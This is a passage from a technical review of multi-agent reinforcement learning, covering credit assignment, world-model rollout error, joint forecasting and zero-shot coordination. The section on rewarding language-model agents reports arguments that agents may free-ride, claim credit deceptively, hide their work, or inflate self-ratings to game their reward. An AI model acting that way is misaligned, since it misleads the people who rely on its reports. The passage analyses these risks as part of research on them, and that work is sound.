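Foerster and colleagues could not compute difference rewards by replaying their StarCraft battles, because they could not easily reset the game to an exact earlier state. A world model avoids this problem because it can start from a recorded situation, replace A's action and predict what would have followed.

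For a single step, a model that takes both robots' actions as input can change A's action while holding B's fixed. Over several steps, B would react to the change, so A's estimated credit depends on how well the model predicts B. Suppose the robots get a second try if both wait at first. A goes while B waits, and the team earns 10. To calculate A's credit, the model simulates A waiting both times. If B would really have gone on the second try, the team would have earned $-1 + 10 = 9$, so going first was worth only 1 point. A model that wrongly predicts that B would keep waiting estimates a team total of $-1 - 1 = -2$ and gives A 12 points of credit.

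The effect of this error depends on how the learning algorithm uses the prediction. If the algorithm subtracts the −2 from real rewards, A gets 12 for going and $9 - (-2) = 11$ for waiting, which still differ by the correct 1 point. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that a learned critic's error passes unchanged into the measured contribution, but doesn't bias the average update if the critic's prediction doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

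The policy loses this protection when it trains entirely on imagined rollouts. Both values then come from the model, which predicts 10 for going and −2 for waiting. A would learn to give up 5 points to go first, even though going first gains only 1 point.

### What separate learners can know about credit

Foerster and colleagues measured the value of joint training in battles from the original StarCraft game, with 35 training runs per method. The table shows average win rates in per cent, using the better of two versions of the independent critics:

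| Battle | Independent critics | Central critic with an ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines per side | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines per side | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths per side | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots per side | 27 | 39 | 47 |

On three of the four battles, most of the improvement came from the central critic, and the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 8 points.

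But assigning credit more accurately doesn't guarantee that a team performs better. When Rashid and colleagues compared methods on 14 SMAC scenarios, QMIX had the highest overall win rate, while COMA did much worse than even independent Q-learning. They attribute this to COMA needing data from its current policies, whereas the Q-learning methods could reuse data from old battles.

A separate learner has no record of B's action, so it can't hold that action fixed and can only average over what B usually does. If both robots go half of the time, the reward averages 0 when A goes and 4.5 when A waits, or 2.25 overall. A therefore gives going a credit of −2.25, even after a meeting that earned 10. This signal is sensible because, if the averages were exact, A's updates would have the same mean as COMA's and no noise.

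But non-stationarity affects credit as well as predictions. If B starts going only 20% of the time, the correct credit for going becomes +2.4. A has to relearn it from new meetings, which a central critic would not need to do. An agent that sees B's action, or receives a message about it afterwards, could also avoid relearning the credit by learning the payoff of each pair of actions from its own records.

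### When agents and tasks come and go

Most credit methods assume a fixed team and task. If a robot reduces a fire by half and leaves to recharge before another robot puts it out, the first robot is not there to learn from the reward when it arrives.

In October 2025, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, tested such conditions in a simulated wildfire with three firefighters on a 3-by-3 grid. The firefighters could not move and only chose whether to fight a fire. The researchers introduced three kinds of change, separately and all together:

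- agents became unavailable while they recharged or repaired equipment;
- fires grew, shrank or broke out during an episode;
- an agent's range, capacity and power changed as its equipment wore out or was repaired.

They trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to study temporal credit and MAPPO to study structural credit, each for 160,000 episodes, then evaluated the policies in 250 runs. Both algorithms earned the most reward when nothing changed. Changes in agents and tasks reduced it considerably, changes in equipment reduced it less, and all three together reduced it most. The researchers show these losses in a chart, and the only effect they quantify is that training took about 1.2 times as long to converge.

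Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that openness causes credit to go to the wrong agents and actions. Their results fit this explanation, since the training errors also became much less stable, but the experiment can't establish it. A firefighter who is recharging can't fight fires, so even a team with perfect credit assignment would earn less reward. A convincing test would compare each trained team with the best possible team under the same conditions, or give one group of learners the correct credit.

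### Rewarding language-model agents for their contribution

Teams of language-model agents often receive a single reward for their final answer, so an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, lists this free-riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) gives a measured example from ReMA, where one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank steps and had much less influence on the result than the planner.

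Research on this problem is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, includes 56 core methods, only four of them for several agents. One recent system, *LangMARL* (2026), uses a central critic that reads the whole record of an episode and describes each agent's contribution in words. The agents learn from these descriptions and then act alone.

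Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use a removal test instead. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score without help:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

A Thinker that adds nothing therefore gets no credit. In the main comparison, which covered four models and up to five mathematics tests, this credit led to higher accuracy than a shared reward in 13 of 18 cases. The results varied widely. On the AMC23 test, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The removal test used extra computation, so the comparison was not entirely fair to the shared reward.

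Ben-Gal and Tong found that learning from each agent's estimated contribution had a clearer benefit in larger teams. They trained teams of nine agents on school mathematics problems, with a router that picked one agent's answer at random. Agents that learned from their estimated contribution did better than agents with a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, and tolerated twice the learning rate. There was no reliable difference in teams of three. The agents worked on the problems separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about close coordination.

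Rewarding contribution may create bad incentives of its own. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that if an agent's reward depends on how much it appears to have contributed, it has reason to free-ride, claim credit deceptively and hide its work so that others can't take credit for it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see one another's code might start to disguise their own contributions.

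This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who expect contribution-based credit to discourage free-riding. The disagreement largely depends on how a system measures contribution. In a sound removal test, an agent can't change the score the team would get without it, so it can raise its credit only by improving the team's result, not by claiming credit for it.

Rules that divide the reward among agents lack this safeguard. Suppose two agents both have the right answer, and a router chooses the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If only the chosen agent gets the reward, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, even though the team would do just as well without it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains agents to be chosen at their competitors' expense. In eight small systems they could calculate exactly, the rule always produced a worse team than a shared reward did. Their tests with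 language models did not clearly detect the bias.

Agents can also manipulate credit that is based on opinions. Li and colleagues tested a second method in which the agents rate themselves and each other. A higher rating increases an agent's reward when the answer is right and its penalty when the answer is wrong. If training also shapes the ratings, an agent can gain by exaggerating its role whenever the team is right more than half the time. The ratings affect the reward much less than the correctness of the answer does, which limits the gain but doesn't remove the incentive.

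Both 2026 studies measured how accurately the agents solved problems, and Ben-Gal and Tong also measured the noise in training. Neither study shows whether agents learn to exaggerate or hide their work, so Anderson's prediction still needs a direct test.

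## How far ahead can joint predictions be trusted?

Planning and simulated credit both depend on imagined rollouts, which become less reliable with every step. The world model predicts the first step from a real observation and each later step from the previous prediction, so errors carry forward. If A's model places B ten centimetres too far from the door, it may predict that B will arrive too late to block the doorway. It will then predict every later step as if the doorway were clear. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, these errors can push a rollout away from the situations in the training data and eventually into physically impossible behaviour.

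Planners can make the problem worse. A planner looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate plans are each really worth 5 points, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 10 points.

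### How errors grow

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models of linked entities, such as software tools that call one another. When the links stay fixed, the error after $k$ steps has the limit

$$e_k \le L^k e_0 + \epsilon\, \frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

Here $e_0$ is the error at the start, $\epsilon$ is the most error the model can add in one step, and $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. Suppose the model starts without error and adds at most 1 cm per step. With $L = 0.9$, old errors fade, and the total never exceeds 10 cm. With $L = 1.1$ and the same accuracy per step, the bound is 32 cm after 15 steps and more than 11 metres after 50.

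Adding agents can raise $L$ even if the model predicts each one as well as before. Suppose the error in each robot's predicted position shrinks by 10% at every step but also gains 5% of every other robot's error, because the robots react to one another. If all $n$ robots start with the same error, each step multiplies it by $0.9 + 0.05(n-1)$. After 15 steps, an initial error of 1 cm shrinks to about 0.5 cm with two robots, stays the same with three and grows to about 4.2 cm with five.

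The model may also have to predict which entities affect each other. A wrong position can then produce a wrong link, and the wrong link can produce further wrong positions. Song and Cai describe this with two errors, $e^X$ for the entities and $e^E$ for the links:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e^X_{k+1} \\ e^E_{k+1} \end{pmatrix} \le \begin{pmatrix} L_X & L_E \\ M_X & M_E \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e^X_k \\ e^E_k \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \epsilon_X \\ \epsilon_E \end{pmatrix}$$

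If $L_X = M_E = 0.9$ and neither kind of error affected the other, both would fade. But if each also adds to the other, with $L_E = M_X = 0.2$, the upper bound on both eventually grows by about 10% per step.

These are worst-case limits, and Song and Cai's experiments did not show errors growing steadily. They trained six kinds of model on simulated networks of 50 entities. Five of the six had a lower median error after 32 steps than after one, and the fully connected network, which has the greatest potential to amplify errors, had the lowest error at 32 steps. Still, in every type of network, planning with the model instead of the true dynamics lost much more reward at 32 steps than at one. When the links changed over time, models trained on fixed links had 11 times as much error at 32 steps as models trained on changing links. The simulated entities were not learning agents, however, so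 the experiments don't show how fast errors grow in a team.

### Five agents and fifteen steps

A simple calculation gives a reference point. Suppose a model predicts each of five agents correctly 99% of the time at each step. If all errors are independent, the probability that every prediction is right for 15 steps is

$$0.99^{5 \times 15} = 0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$$

With one agent it would be 86%. With five agents and 100 steps, it would be less than 1%.

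In practice, prediction errors depend on one another. If the model wrongly predicts that B turns left, it will probably also be wrong about everyone who reacts to B. With an average accuracy of 99%, the chance that all 75 predictions in a 15-step rollout are correct can be anywhere from 25% to 99%. It is 25% if no rollout contains more than one error, because the 75 separate risks of 1% then add up to 75%, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of rollouts.

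The calculation also ignores that accuracy tends to fall as the model predicts further beyond its last real observation. But many errors don't matter. For example, A can plan well without knowing exactly where a distant robot will stop.

### Two cars at a junction

An accurate forecast for each agent doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the group. Suppose cars A and B approach a junction from different roads, and each can drive straight on, turn or wait. The table shows how often each combination occurs in recorded traffic:

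| | B straight | B turns | B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A turns | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| A waits | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The most likely path for each of the two cars is straight on, with a probability of 40%. But if a planner combines these two paths, it predicts a collision that never happens in the data. Treating the cars as independent still gives the collision a probability of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. Each car's probabilities are correct, so a test that scores the cars separately would not detect the problem.

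A joint forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of paths. It can do this by predicting one car first and the other conditionally:

$$\Pr(x_A, x_B) = \Pr(x_A)\, \Pr(x_B \mid x_A)$$

In the example, $\Pr(\text{B straight} \mid \text{A straight}) = 0$, so the joint forecast no longer includes the collision. The drawback is the number of combinations. If eight cars have six possible paths each, forecasting each car separately involves only 48 paths, but forecasting them jointly involves about 1.7 million combinations. A practical system can check only some of these and may miss a rare one that ends in a crash.

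### The frozen robot

Separate forecasts can also make a robot too cautious to move. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor where five people are walking. It predicts each person's path as if the robot were not there, and finds that each person has a 20% chance of being in its way. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one person blocks the robot is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. A robot that accepts at most a 5% risk will stay where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

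Forecasts of this kind leave out how people respond to the robot, so making them more accurate would not solve the problem. If a person who would otherwise be in the way steps aside 95% of the time, the risk from each person falls to 1% and the total risk to 4.9%, so the robot can cross.

Relying on this cooperation is risky if the model overestimates it. If people step aside only 80% of the time, the total risk is more than 18%. Planners also tend to choose plans that look better because of such errors, so the robot might keep choosing routes where the model overestimates how often others will give way.

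A world model that takes every agent's action as input does not by itself avoid the frozen robot problem, because the robot still has to supply the other agents' actions. If it supplies their usual actions, it again ignores how they would respond to what it does. A model that learns the other agents' behavior as part of the environment includes their responses, but only to actions like those the robot has already tried.

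### Imagined states that cannot all be true

Deihim and colleagues argue that rollout lengths that work for one agent often become infeasible with several, because each agent adds errors that spread through the rest of the rollout. In their system, MATWM, the agents' separate rollouts can also contradict each other. By the tenth imagined step, A's rollout may show A leaving the doorway while B waits, and B's rollout may show the opposite. The rollouts can also get out of step, so an action B takes in its own imagined situation makes no sense in A's. MATWM therefore needs its teammate predictor.

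When agents predict separately, the chance that their predictions conflict rises quickly with the size of the team. If five agents each sample an event with a 50% probability, they all get the same result only about 6% of the time. In a joint rollout, the model samples the result once for the whole team, so the agents always agree, but they also share any error. If the model wrongly predicts that an enemy has died, every agent's next steps depend on that mistake.

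Conflicting rollouts do less harm in training a policy than in making a joint plan. To train its policy, A needs rollouts in which B's different behaviours occur as often as they really would, but each rollout doesn't need to match one of B's rollouts. If a planner combined A's best rollout with B's best rollout, however, it might send both robots through the door at the same time.

MATWM outperforms MAMBA, which computes a joint state for the team, but the two systems also differ in their networks and training schedules, so we can't tell whether the joint state caused the difference in performance.

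### Does looking further ahead help?

Wang and colleagues tested horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps on eight SMAC maps. They compared MetaMind, which infers other agents' goals and plans while it acts, with MARIE. MARIE's policy acts without a world model, so its horizon is presumably the length of the rollouts used for training.

Win rates for both MetaMind and MARIE generally rose as the prediction horizon increased from 5 to 15 steps. Extending it to 20 steps brought little or no further gain, and performance fell on some of the maps that require longer coordination, though MetaMind declined less than MARIE. At 15 steps on the 2c_vs_64zg map, MetaMind won 43.0% of battles and MARIE won 38.4%.

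Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to compounding errors and growing uncertainty. MetaMind's search method could also explain it. With ten possible actions, there are $10^{15}$ sequences of 15 steps and $10^{20}$ sequences of 20, so the same number of random draws covers a much smaller share of the longer sequences. Testing the planner with a perfect simulator could separate the two causes. If win rates still stopped rising at 15 steps, errors in the world model would not be the reason.

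The test also provides little evidence that inferring goals extends the useful horizon. Inferring goals reduced the decline at 20 steps, but both systems levelled off at about the same point. Wang and colleagues list a maximum episode length of 500 steps, so a 20-step rollout covers only a small part of a long battle.

### When the more accurate model plans worse

A reproduction from August 2026 shows that lowering a model's one-step error does not always extend the horizon, even with a single agent. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts encoded images. The agent had to reach a goal in an arena with two rooms connected by a door. Singh trained two of the versions and took the third from the model's original designers.

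The table shows the percentage of goals reached in 50 episodes. The one-step error is relative to the error from predicting that nothing moves, so a value below 1 is better than that prediction.

| One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| 0.410 | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.116 | 94 | 20 | 26 |
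| Random actions | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the most accurate version did slightly better than the middle one.

The two more accurate versions overshot the distant goals. With 50 steps allowed, they finished an average of 117 and 123 units away, compared with 111 for random actions and 41 for the least accurate version. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make extreme actions look clearly best, so the planner chooses them and goes too far, but did not test this explanation.

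There are other possible causes. The least accurate version received one frame of history and the other two received three, so accuracy may not explain the difference. Singh also trained each version only once. The planner carried out each planned sequence in full before planning again, which gave it few chances to correct an overshoot.

This single-agent result shows that one-step error is an unreliable way to choose a model for long-range planning. In a team, the choice would also depend on how well the model predicts the other agents' responses. The result can't show how much worse the problem becomes when other agents react.

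### What can limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. MA-JEPA, for example, predicts only five steps ahead. The planner then depends more on $\mathcal{Q}$, its estimate of the reward that comes later. Suppose a team earns 1 point per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99. The total discounted reward is 100, and a 15-step rollout covers only 14 of it. The other 86 points have to come from $\mathcal{Q}$, which may be inaccurate if teammates have changed their behaviour since it was trained.

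Frequent replanning replaces predicted states with real observations. If A carries out only one action before looking again, an error in B's predicted position doesn't have time to grow. But replanning doesn't correct the model. If the model wrongly predicts that B will give way, every new plan will repeat the error until B fails to give way, and by then it may be too late to brake. Replanning can also make A harder to predict, especially if B is relying on a plan that A announced earlier.

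Coarser time steps reduce the number of predictions. Dividing 100 steps into blocks of five leaves 20 predictions per agent. For five agents with independent errors, the chance of a perfect rollout rises from 0.7% to 37% if each prediction is still 99% accurate. But predicting five steps at once is usually harder, and larger steps help only if the accuracy of each prediction stays above $0.99^5$, or about 95%.

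Larger steps may also limit what an agent can do. Singh's most accurate version had an error of 0.068 when given the five actions actually taken in a block, but 0.116 when given their average repeated five times, which was the only kind of input the planner could provide. In a team, a robot that holds one action for a whole block may react too late if another robot changes course.

A planner can use uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop trusting a rollout. For example, it can compare predictions from several world models that were trained separately. If their predictions of what B will do at step 12 differ, the planner can end the rollout there or reduce the value of plans that depend on that action. However, models trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction, particularly if the data doesn't include B's response to an unusual action. Accounting for uncertainty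 can also bring back the frozen robot problem if the planner adds up the risk from each person without allowing for how people will react to the robot.

Another approach is to train the model on longer rollouts, so that it learns to work from its own imperfect predictions. Song and Cai combined this with limits on how much the network could amplify errors and with extra weight on the most connected entities. Their model's median error after 48 steps was 18% lower than that of an earlier graph model. But a standard network without these additions had even lower error, so the method's benefit is uncertain. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews most of these remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

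### How to test plans over hundreds of steps

A 200-step plan for five agents involves 1,000 individual predictions. If errors were independent, each prediction would have to be about 99.99% accurate for a 90% chance that all of them are right. But a planner can choose well without predicting everything, as long as it ranks the available plans correctly. The most useful evidence of how far to trust its predictions would therefore come from the decisions it makes.

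A suitable task would make an early joint choice matter much later. For example, robots could enter a warehouse from opposite ends and choose between single-lane aisles that each take 200 steps to cross. Two robots that enter the same aisle from opposite ends would block each other, and they would meet too late to choose another aisle. The entrances and destinations would have to vary so that the robots couldn't rely on a memorised route or a fixed convention.

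Researchers could then compare planners that look 15, 50 and 200 steps ahead, giving each the same computing budget and the same method for estimating later rewards. They should repeat the training several times and vary the number of robots. In some runs, they should also replace the joint forecasts with separate ones to test whether predicting combinations makes a difference.

The researchers should also check the forecasts at several distances. If the model gives a set of plans a 90% chance of avoiding a blockage, about 90% of them should succeed, whether the possible blockage is 20 or 200 steps away. The researchers should also make one robot take an unexpected aisle and compare the other robots' predicted responses with their real ones. If the 200-step planner did no better than the 15-step planner, the extra 185 steps of prediction would not be useful in that task, even if they looked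 realistic.

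## Can agents coordinate with partners they never trained with?

An agent can predict its teammates almost perfectly and still fail with a partner it never trained with. Suppose two companies each train a pair of robots at the doorway. The first pair learns that the robot from the north goes first, and the second pair learns that the robot from the south does. Both pairs earn 10 points at every meeting. But if a robot from the first company comes from the north and meets one from the second company coming from the south, both go and crash. If they swap sides, both wait.

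Researchers call a test self-play if the agents trained together and cross-play if they trained separately. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents $i$ and $j$ as the average over both ways of giving them the two roles:

$$J(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) + J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\big]$$

Here $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$'s policy in the first role, and $J$ on the right is the expected total reward. For the two companies' robots, the score is $(-10 - 1)/2 = -5.5$, compared with 10 in self-play.

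The robots' world models have the same weakness. The first company's model was trained only on examples in which robots from the south wait, so it predicts with near certainty that the next one will wait. Its predictions about behaviour hold only for robots that share the convention. More practice with the same partner would make the model more confident but no more accurate about strangers.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that work together at their first meeting, without having trained together or exchanged messages beforehand.

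### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A team that trains together settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and earns 1 every time. Nothing distinguishes these levers from one another, so another team may well settle on a different one. If each team's choice is random, players from two separately trained teams choose the same lever with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. If both choose the distinct lever, they earn 0.9. Ordinary team training never teaches them to choose it, because a team that can agree on a lever earns more with any of the other nine.

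Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds the distinct lever by changing the training objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

$\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries. Each symmetry $\phi$ renames states, actions and observations without changing the transition probabilities, rewards or observation probabilities. The agent trains with a partner that follows the same policy under a random renaming from $\Phi$. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random renaming at the start of every episode.

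In the lever game, the renamings shuffle the nine equal levers but leave the distinct one in place. Suppose a policy chooses the distinct lever with probability $x$. Since shuffling spreads the partner's other choices evenly over the nine levers, the average reward is

$$0.9x^2 + \frac{(1-x)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $x = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $x = 1$. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents settled on the distinct lever and earned 0.9, both in training and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with partners they hadn't trained with.

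Other-Play can't create a convention when the options in a game are interchangeable. At the doorway, swapping north and south leaves every reward unchanged. A robot that follows "north goes first" meets a partner with the same rule half the time and one with the opposite rule otherwise, so it averages $(10 - 5.5)/2 = 2.25$. The best policy under Other-Play is to go with probability $11/31$ from either side, which again earns 2.9. But suppose the ground slopes, and the team earns 10 if the northern robot goes first and 9.9 if the southern one does. North and south are then no longer interchangeable, and separately trained robots can all settle on "north goes first".

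### What Other-Play takes for granted

Someone has to tell the training program which symmetries the game has. This is easy for ten levers, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding symmetries is computationally hard in general. They avoided the problem by training agents at several levels, each a best response to the one below, and updating all levels together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a way to learn symmetries, including some that go beyond renaming.

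Other-Play also assumes that the partner's designers use Other-Play. Hu and colleagues prove that no other learning rule would then give an agent a better result. But a partner trained by ordinary self-play will pull one of the nine equal levers, and the Other-Play agent will earn nothing. A random choice among the nine would earn 0.11 on average.

Finally, Other-Play ignores what things are called. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark because they share ideas about where people meet. The method deliberately avoids such clues because designers can't be sure a stranger will interpret them the same way.

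### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The players give each other hints about the colours and numbers of their cards and try to play the cards in order, scoring up to 25 points. Renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetries.

Each training method produced 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, ready to discard or unknown.

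| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores differ by up to 20 points. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards, which made them less likely to develop private codes.

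They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It scored much lower with people, partly because they were not expert players. But the Other-Play agent did much better with the same group, so success across random seeds is weak evidence of success with people.

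Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied the details of how programmers might implement Other-Play. They found that the usual test, which pairs agents trained with different random seeds, was a reasonable substitute for this more thorough one. Their result applies to agents trained by the same method. Partners trained by another method can be much harder to work with, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports for most earlier methods in the cooking game Overcooked.

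### Many kitchens instead of many partners

In Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen and have to cook and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. Researchers used to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them with many different partners in a single kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents only by self-play, but in many kitchens, which a program generated at random from about $10^{17}$ possible layouts.

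Jha and colleagues compared these agents with three kinds of agent that trained in a single kitchen. The first used independent PPO, the second practised with a population of partners, and the third, called E3T, practised with a partly random partner and learned to predict its actions. All trained for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, the population-trained and E3T agents scored zero with unfamiliar partners, while the agents trained in many kitchens still coordinated. The agents trained in many kitchens also had the best reported cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens, which they had not seen in training.

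Cross-play scores can be high just because every training run happens to produce the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with agents trained by other methods, and found that their agents did well there too.

In a study with 80 people, the agents trained in many kitchens did better than the population-trained agents but worse than E3T, which had practised in the two kitchens used for the test. Participants still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as the best partners, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that the agents' readiness to adapt lowered their scores when a person played poorly.

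These results may be weaker evidence about conventions than they seem. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with strangers in the original game largely because a stranger leads them into situations they have never encountered. Adding such situations to training removed much of the difficulty, so Gessler and colleagues consider the original game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Training in many kitchens may also help by exposing agents to a wider range of situations.

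A world model trained without examples of A and B stuck in a corner needs more varied data, but one trained on thousands of doorway meetings that all followed the rule "north goes first" needs a way to recognise a partner that follows a different rule. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of Overcooked in which training on varied situations is not enough to coordinate with new partners. Some of its tasks require partners to work out a shared code while they play.

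### Rules of the road

Agents trained separately can also learn different conventions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested what happens when two language models have learned to pull over for an ambulance on opposite sides of the road. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. GPT-4 wrote the training questions and answers, and people checked them. In this data, American drivers moved to the right and Indian drivers to the left.

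In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A version of GPT-4 that could interpret images described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if the two choices blocked the ambulance. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

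Both fine-tuned models tried to let the ambulance through, and each followed a rule that works where everyone shares it. The pair without fine-tuning was two copies of the same model, so its 5% failure rate is closer to a self-play result than to a test with unfamiliar partners. A pair of models with the same American training would have been a useful further control, because frequent failures in that pair would have meant that the fine-tuning itself was partly to blame. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the complex sensors and continuous control of real driving.

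### When a convention seems natural

Hayler and colleagues found similar failures among newer language models that nobody had trained on opposing rules. In their game, Cat & Dog, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob sees only the light unless Alice removes the wall. He can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5 points.

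A team with a shared code can earn 10 points by using the light to signal "cat" or "dog". But a stranger is as likely to take the signal to mean one as the other, so guessing earns 0 points on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points and, like choosing the 0.9 lever, doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.

Most pairs of models from different makers scored far below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning was inherently better, but then used "light on" for the cat because the first signal "usually" goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean the dog and called this the natural convention. The names of things, which Other-Play ignores, led each model to expect agreement that did not exist.

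Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy didn't help. When GPT-5.2 was told this, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to work out which animal it was.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving all the models the same short text of general principles for coordination. With it, pairs from different makers consistently removed the wall and earned 5. This still counts as zero-shot coordination, because designers may agree in advance on principles that don't refer to a particular game. However, the makers have to adopt the same text.

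### Replacing one member of a trained team

Wang and colleagues compared the main kinds of multi-agent world model on eight SMAC maps, which none of the experiments above did. For each map, they trained a population of agents, then replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. The physics of the battle stayed the same, but the newcomer might follow different conventions.

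MetaMind then adapted to the newcomer through limited fine-tuning. This step adjusts the network $\Omega$, which infers a belief from an action, using only the new partner's visible actions:

$$L_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_t \big\| \mathcal{D}(\Omega(a_t, \hat g_t), a_t, \hat g_t) - \bar\Omega(a_{t+1}, \hat g_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the partner's action, $\hat g_t$ its estimated goal and $\bar\Omega$ a slowly changing copy of $\Omega$. The transition model $\mathcal{D}$ stays fixed. The loss is small if the belief inferred from one action leads to the belief inferred from the next. It therefore rewards consistent beliefs about the partner, though these may still be wrong.

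| Win rate after the replacement, averaged over eight maps | MetaMind | MARIE |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 62.7% | 25.9% |
| 25th percentile | 59.4% | 23.0% |

The two systems had performed almost equally with unchanged teams, so the replacement reduced MARIE's performance much more than MetaMind's. MetaMind's advantage also held at the 25th percentile, so it did not come from a few lucky pairings.

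DCWMC, the baseline whose agents exchange learned messages, did badly. Wang and colleagues report that coordination collapsed because the newcomer and the team no longer used the same code and couldn't interpret each other's messages. A learned code is itself a convention, and if agents' policies depend on messages, losing the code can be worse than having no messages. Agents would not have this problem if all their makers published and followed the same code.

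The results favour the third view, inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour, over privately learned messages and a fixed policy from joint training. But planning could account for part of MetaMind's lead, as it could with unchanged teams, and so could the fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues describe only for MetaMind. The comparison also leaves out agents that infer a partner's habits in context, the most promising version of the second view.

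More importantly, the replacements came from Wang and colleagues' own training populations. They had learned the same task by the same method, which suits a system that interprets others as if they were itself. A robot from another manufacturer could have a different network design, body and goal. The test therefore shows that MetaMind copes better with new partners trained the same way, but not that it can work with unfamiliar agents in general.

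### Partners from outside the laboratory

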